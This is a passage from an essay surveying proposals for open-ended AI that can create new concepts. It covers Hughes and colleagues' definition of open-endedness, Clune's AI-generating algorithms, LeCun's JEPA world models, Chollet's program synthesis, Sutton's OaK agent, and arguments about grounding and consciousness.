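Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness by a system's output instead of its internal concepts. An observer sees the system's outputs one at a time and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's average error in predicting output number T after seeing the first t outputs. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

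1. *Novelty*: for every t and every T after t, there is a later output T′ that is harder to predict, so ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
2. *Learnability*: seeing more outputs always helps, so ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

A screen of random noise fails the first condition, because once the observer has learned how the noise is distributed, later pictures are no harder to predict. A screen that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the second, because earlier channels don't help to predict the next one.

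However, a trivial program that invents nothing can satisfy the definition. Suppose it prints one random digit, then repeats that digit and adds another, and so on, so that output number T has T digits. An observer who has seen t outputs knows the first t digits and must guess the remaining T − t, getting about 0.9 × (T − t) of them wrong. This error rises with T and falls with t, as the definition requires.

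Hughes and colleagues could reply that people don't care about random digits. In their definition, the observer's measure of error represents what the observer finds interesting. But the definition then relies on the observer's standard to separate discovery from trivia, and it requires that standard to be fixed before the observer knows anything about the system. A system could therefore satisfy the definition without revising any standard, which counts against step 2 of the argument. The definition also doesn't easily accommodate discoveries that change what is worth observing, as Darwin's theory did for fossils.

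By this definition, DeepMind's AlphaGo was open-ended for human Go players, who could learn from its new strategies and still be surprised by later ones. An observer who already knew perfect play would find nothing new. AdA, a DeepMind agent trained on 25 billion variants of simulated 3D tasks, began to run out of novelty after about a month. POET will also stop producing surprises once its walkers can cross every course its settings allow.

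Hughes and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models were not open-ended, because they learn from a fixed dataset that an observer could eventually learn too. They allowed exceptions when developers retrain a model on new data or when an outside check guides what it does in context. These exceptions cover many of the successful systems since then, including AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve. Hughes and colleagues recommend reinforcement learning, self-improvement, automatically generated tasks and evolutionary search, all of which build on existing models. If such systems kept levelling off as AdA did, even with richer tasks and more computing, that would count against the whole approach.

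### Letting an algorithm design the system

In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) proposes leaving much more of the design to machines. An AI-generating algorithm would learn how to build a general AI by searching for the network's structure, its learning rule, and the environments in which it learns. The algorithm could form new primitives at every level, and the system it produced might not resemble a language model at all.

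One of Clune's arguments comes from the history of computer vision. Researchers first tried to program vision by hand. They then designed features such as edge detectors and let a learning algorithm combine them. From about 2012, they had enough data and computing power to let networks learn the features as well, and the results improved. Clune expects learned designs to replace hand-made ones for the learning systems themselves too.

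The other argument is that biological evolution has already produced such systems. A simple process of variation and selection produced people, who can revise their standards, even though evolution's test, leaving descendants, has never changed. So a search with a fixed test can still produce systems that change their own standards. But their aims may not match the test, since people often pursue aims that have nothing to do with leaving descendants.

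Clune concedes that evolution needed "unfathomable amounts of computation", so evolution shows that the approach is possible but not that anyone could get enough computing power to use it. He considers generating good environments the hardest and least studied of the three tasks. He helped develop POET, which addresses that task, and the Darwin Gödel Machine. No one has yet combined all three tasks in a system that produces general intelligence from scratch.

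### Predictive world models

Yann LeCun proposes replacing language models with systems that learn how the world behaves, mainly from video and other sensory data, and then plan by predicting the effects of their actions. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, when he left to found a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence.

His preferred design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns part of a video into a list of numbers. Another network predicts the list for a missing or future part. Because the system predicts these lists instead of pixels, it can ignore unpredictable details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. The encoder has to learn which properties are worth representing, so it can form features that no one has named. Training also needs a rule to stop the encoder from giving the same list for every video, which would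 make the predictions perfect but useless.

Meta researchers built a large version, described in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025). They trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to teach it the effects of actions. Given a picture of the desired result, it could plan how robot arms in new laboratories should pick up and move objects. This is good evidence that a system can learn useful features without text. But people already have concepts for everything the robots did, so it isn't evidence of the kind of new primitives that step 2 requires.

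Momennejad and Raileanu object that a JEPA learns to predict states of the world, but its training doesn't particularly encourage it to build a small stock of reusable operations. It is also unclear what a JEPA for mathematics would learn from in place of video. LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes an agent with a built-in cost that it can't change and a trainable part that predicts future costs. The fixed cost would help prevent drift, but by design it also prevents the agent from revising its most basic standard.

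Parts of the idea may also work inside language models. In *LLM-JEPA* (2025), Huang, LeCun and Balestriero added a JEPA-style penalty to ordinary language-model training. The model had to predict, for example, its internal representation of a piece of code from its representation of a description of that code. Its results improved on several tasks. If additions like this gave language models the same understanding of the physical world, there would be less reason to replace them.

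### Program synthesis

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its experience and built-in knowledge. In a 2025 lecture at the start-up investor Y Combinator, he described a system that writes a new program for each task. Neural networks would guide the search by suggesting which pieces of code to try. The system would add generally useful pieces to a shared library for later tasks. Chollet and Mike Knoop founded a company called Ndea to work on this approach.

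The plan is close to DreamCoder's but covers a much broader range of tasks, and it would produce new primitives in the same way. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) describes a system that implements part of this plan. A language model writes programs for ARC puzzles, in which the solver must infer how one coloured grid turns into another, and then refines the programs that come closest. A program that turns grid A into the wrong grid B is still a correct solution to the puzzle "turn A into B", so the system can also learn from its failures. The system solved 52% of the public test puzzles in the first version of ARC.

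That system improves the model's skill at writing programs but doesn't build a library of concepts. It also relies on a language model for its suggestions, so program synthesis may become another addition to language models. GPT-6 Astra's rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3 makes it harder to claim that language models can't adapt to unfamiliar tasks. It is weaker evidence against program synthesis, because a language model can write programs as part of its reasoning. To show that a library of concepts matters, researchers could remove it from a system that has one and measure how much worse the system does on new kinds of task. People would still supply the standard of success, since every puzzle has a correct answer.

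### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, objects to the separation between training a system and using it. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and David Silver argue that agents should learn from long streams of their own interactions with the world, with rewards based on measurable consequences. An agent helping someone get fitter, for example, might be rewarded based on the person's heart rate, sleep and number of steps. The person's feedback could then change how much each measurement counted. This would revise the agent's working standard, but the person's satisfaction would remain the standard guiding those revisions.

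Sutton described a more detailed design, called OaK, in a lecture in 2025. The agent repeats roughly this cycle:

1. It forms features that describe its experience, such as being near a door.
2. It chooses some of these features and sets itself the goal of bringing them about.
3. It learns a way of behaving that achieves each goal, such as walking to the door.
4. It learns to predict where each behaviour leads.
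5. It uses these predictions to make plans, and keeps the features that prove useful for planning.

The agent can use each learned behaviour as a single step in later plans. It can then form new features from old ones and repeat the cycle. It invents its smaller goals, but its overall reward comes from outside and doesn't change.

OaK needs a network that can keep learning indefinitely, which ordinary networks have trouble doing. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each to tell two kinds of picture apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about as low as for a much simpler linear network. Continually resetting a few little-used units largely prevented the decline, but the networks in these experiments were far smaller than a system for open-ended science would be.

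Updating a language model's weights while people use it would change how the model is trained. Sutton would rather replace language models with an OaK agent that learned everything from its own experience. He told Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that language models imitate people and have no real goal in the outside world. But AlphaProof, which Silver and Sutton present as an early example of learning from experience, began with human mathematics. Learning without human data has worked best in games like Go, where a program can play millions of games quickly and cheaply. If agents in slower and more expensive environments learned much faster after training on human text, that would count against starting without it.

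### Grounding, bodies and consciousness

Some critics doubt that any of these designs would be enough. Cao and Yang themselves allow that parts of human creativity may depend on grounding, embodiment or consciousness. A system's symbols are grounded if they are connected to things in the world and not only to other symbols. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared an ungrounded system to a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. The three requirements are different, since a camera could provide some grounding without a body, and a robot could have a body without being conscious.

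Lerchner, who proposed the abstraction barrier, makes a related argument about consciousness in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026). He argues that computation depends on someone's interpretation. The voltages in a chip vary continuously, and a person has to decide which ranges count as 0 and which as 1. He thinks only an experiencing agent can divide the world into meaningful units like this. In his view, a program therefore presupposes concepts it can't have created, and it can simulate consciousness but can't have it. He thinks consciousness depends on a system's physical make-up and not its program, so he doesn't claim that only living things can be conscious.

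Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by what it does, including how it responds to the world and how it affects other states and behaviour. On this view, a pattern of voltages can represent the number five without anyone's interpretation if it reliably occurs when there are five objects and helps the system count, add and act correctly. An acceptable interpretation of the pattern must also predict what the system would do with other inputs, which rules out arbitrary ones. Lerchner could answer that describing something as an "input" already requires an interpreter, so the functionalist argument doesn't settle whether computers can be conscious.

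The distinction between simulating something and having it matters less for inventing concepts. A simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, but a proof that a program writes while simulating a mathematician is still a proof. Likewise, mathematicians could find a definition useful for decades even if the program that wrote it had no experiences.

AlphaZero, which had no body and learned chess only by playing against itself, provides a small example. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), Schut and colleagues looked for patterns in its network that were not typical of human games, and collected positions to illustrate them. Four grandmasters studied some of these positions and then did better at finding AlphaZero's moves in others. With four players and no comparison group, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the new ideas. A defender of the grounding view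 could also object that the patterns became concepts only when people understood them, although a weaker version of AlphaZero had learned them from examples and used them to choose better moves before the grandmasters saw them.
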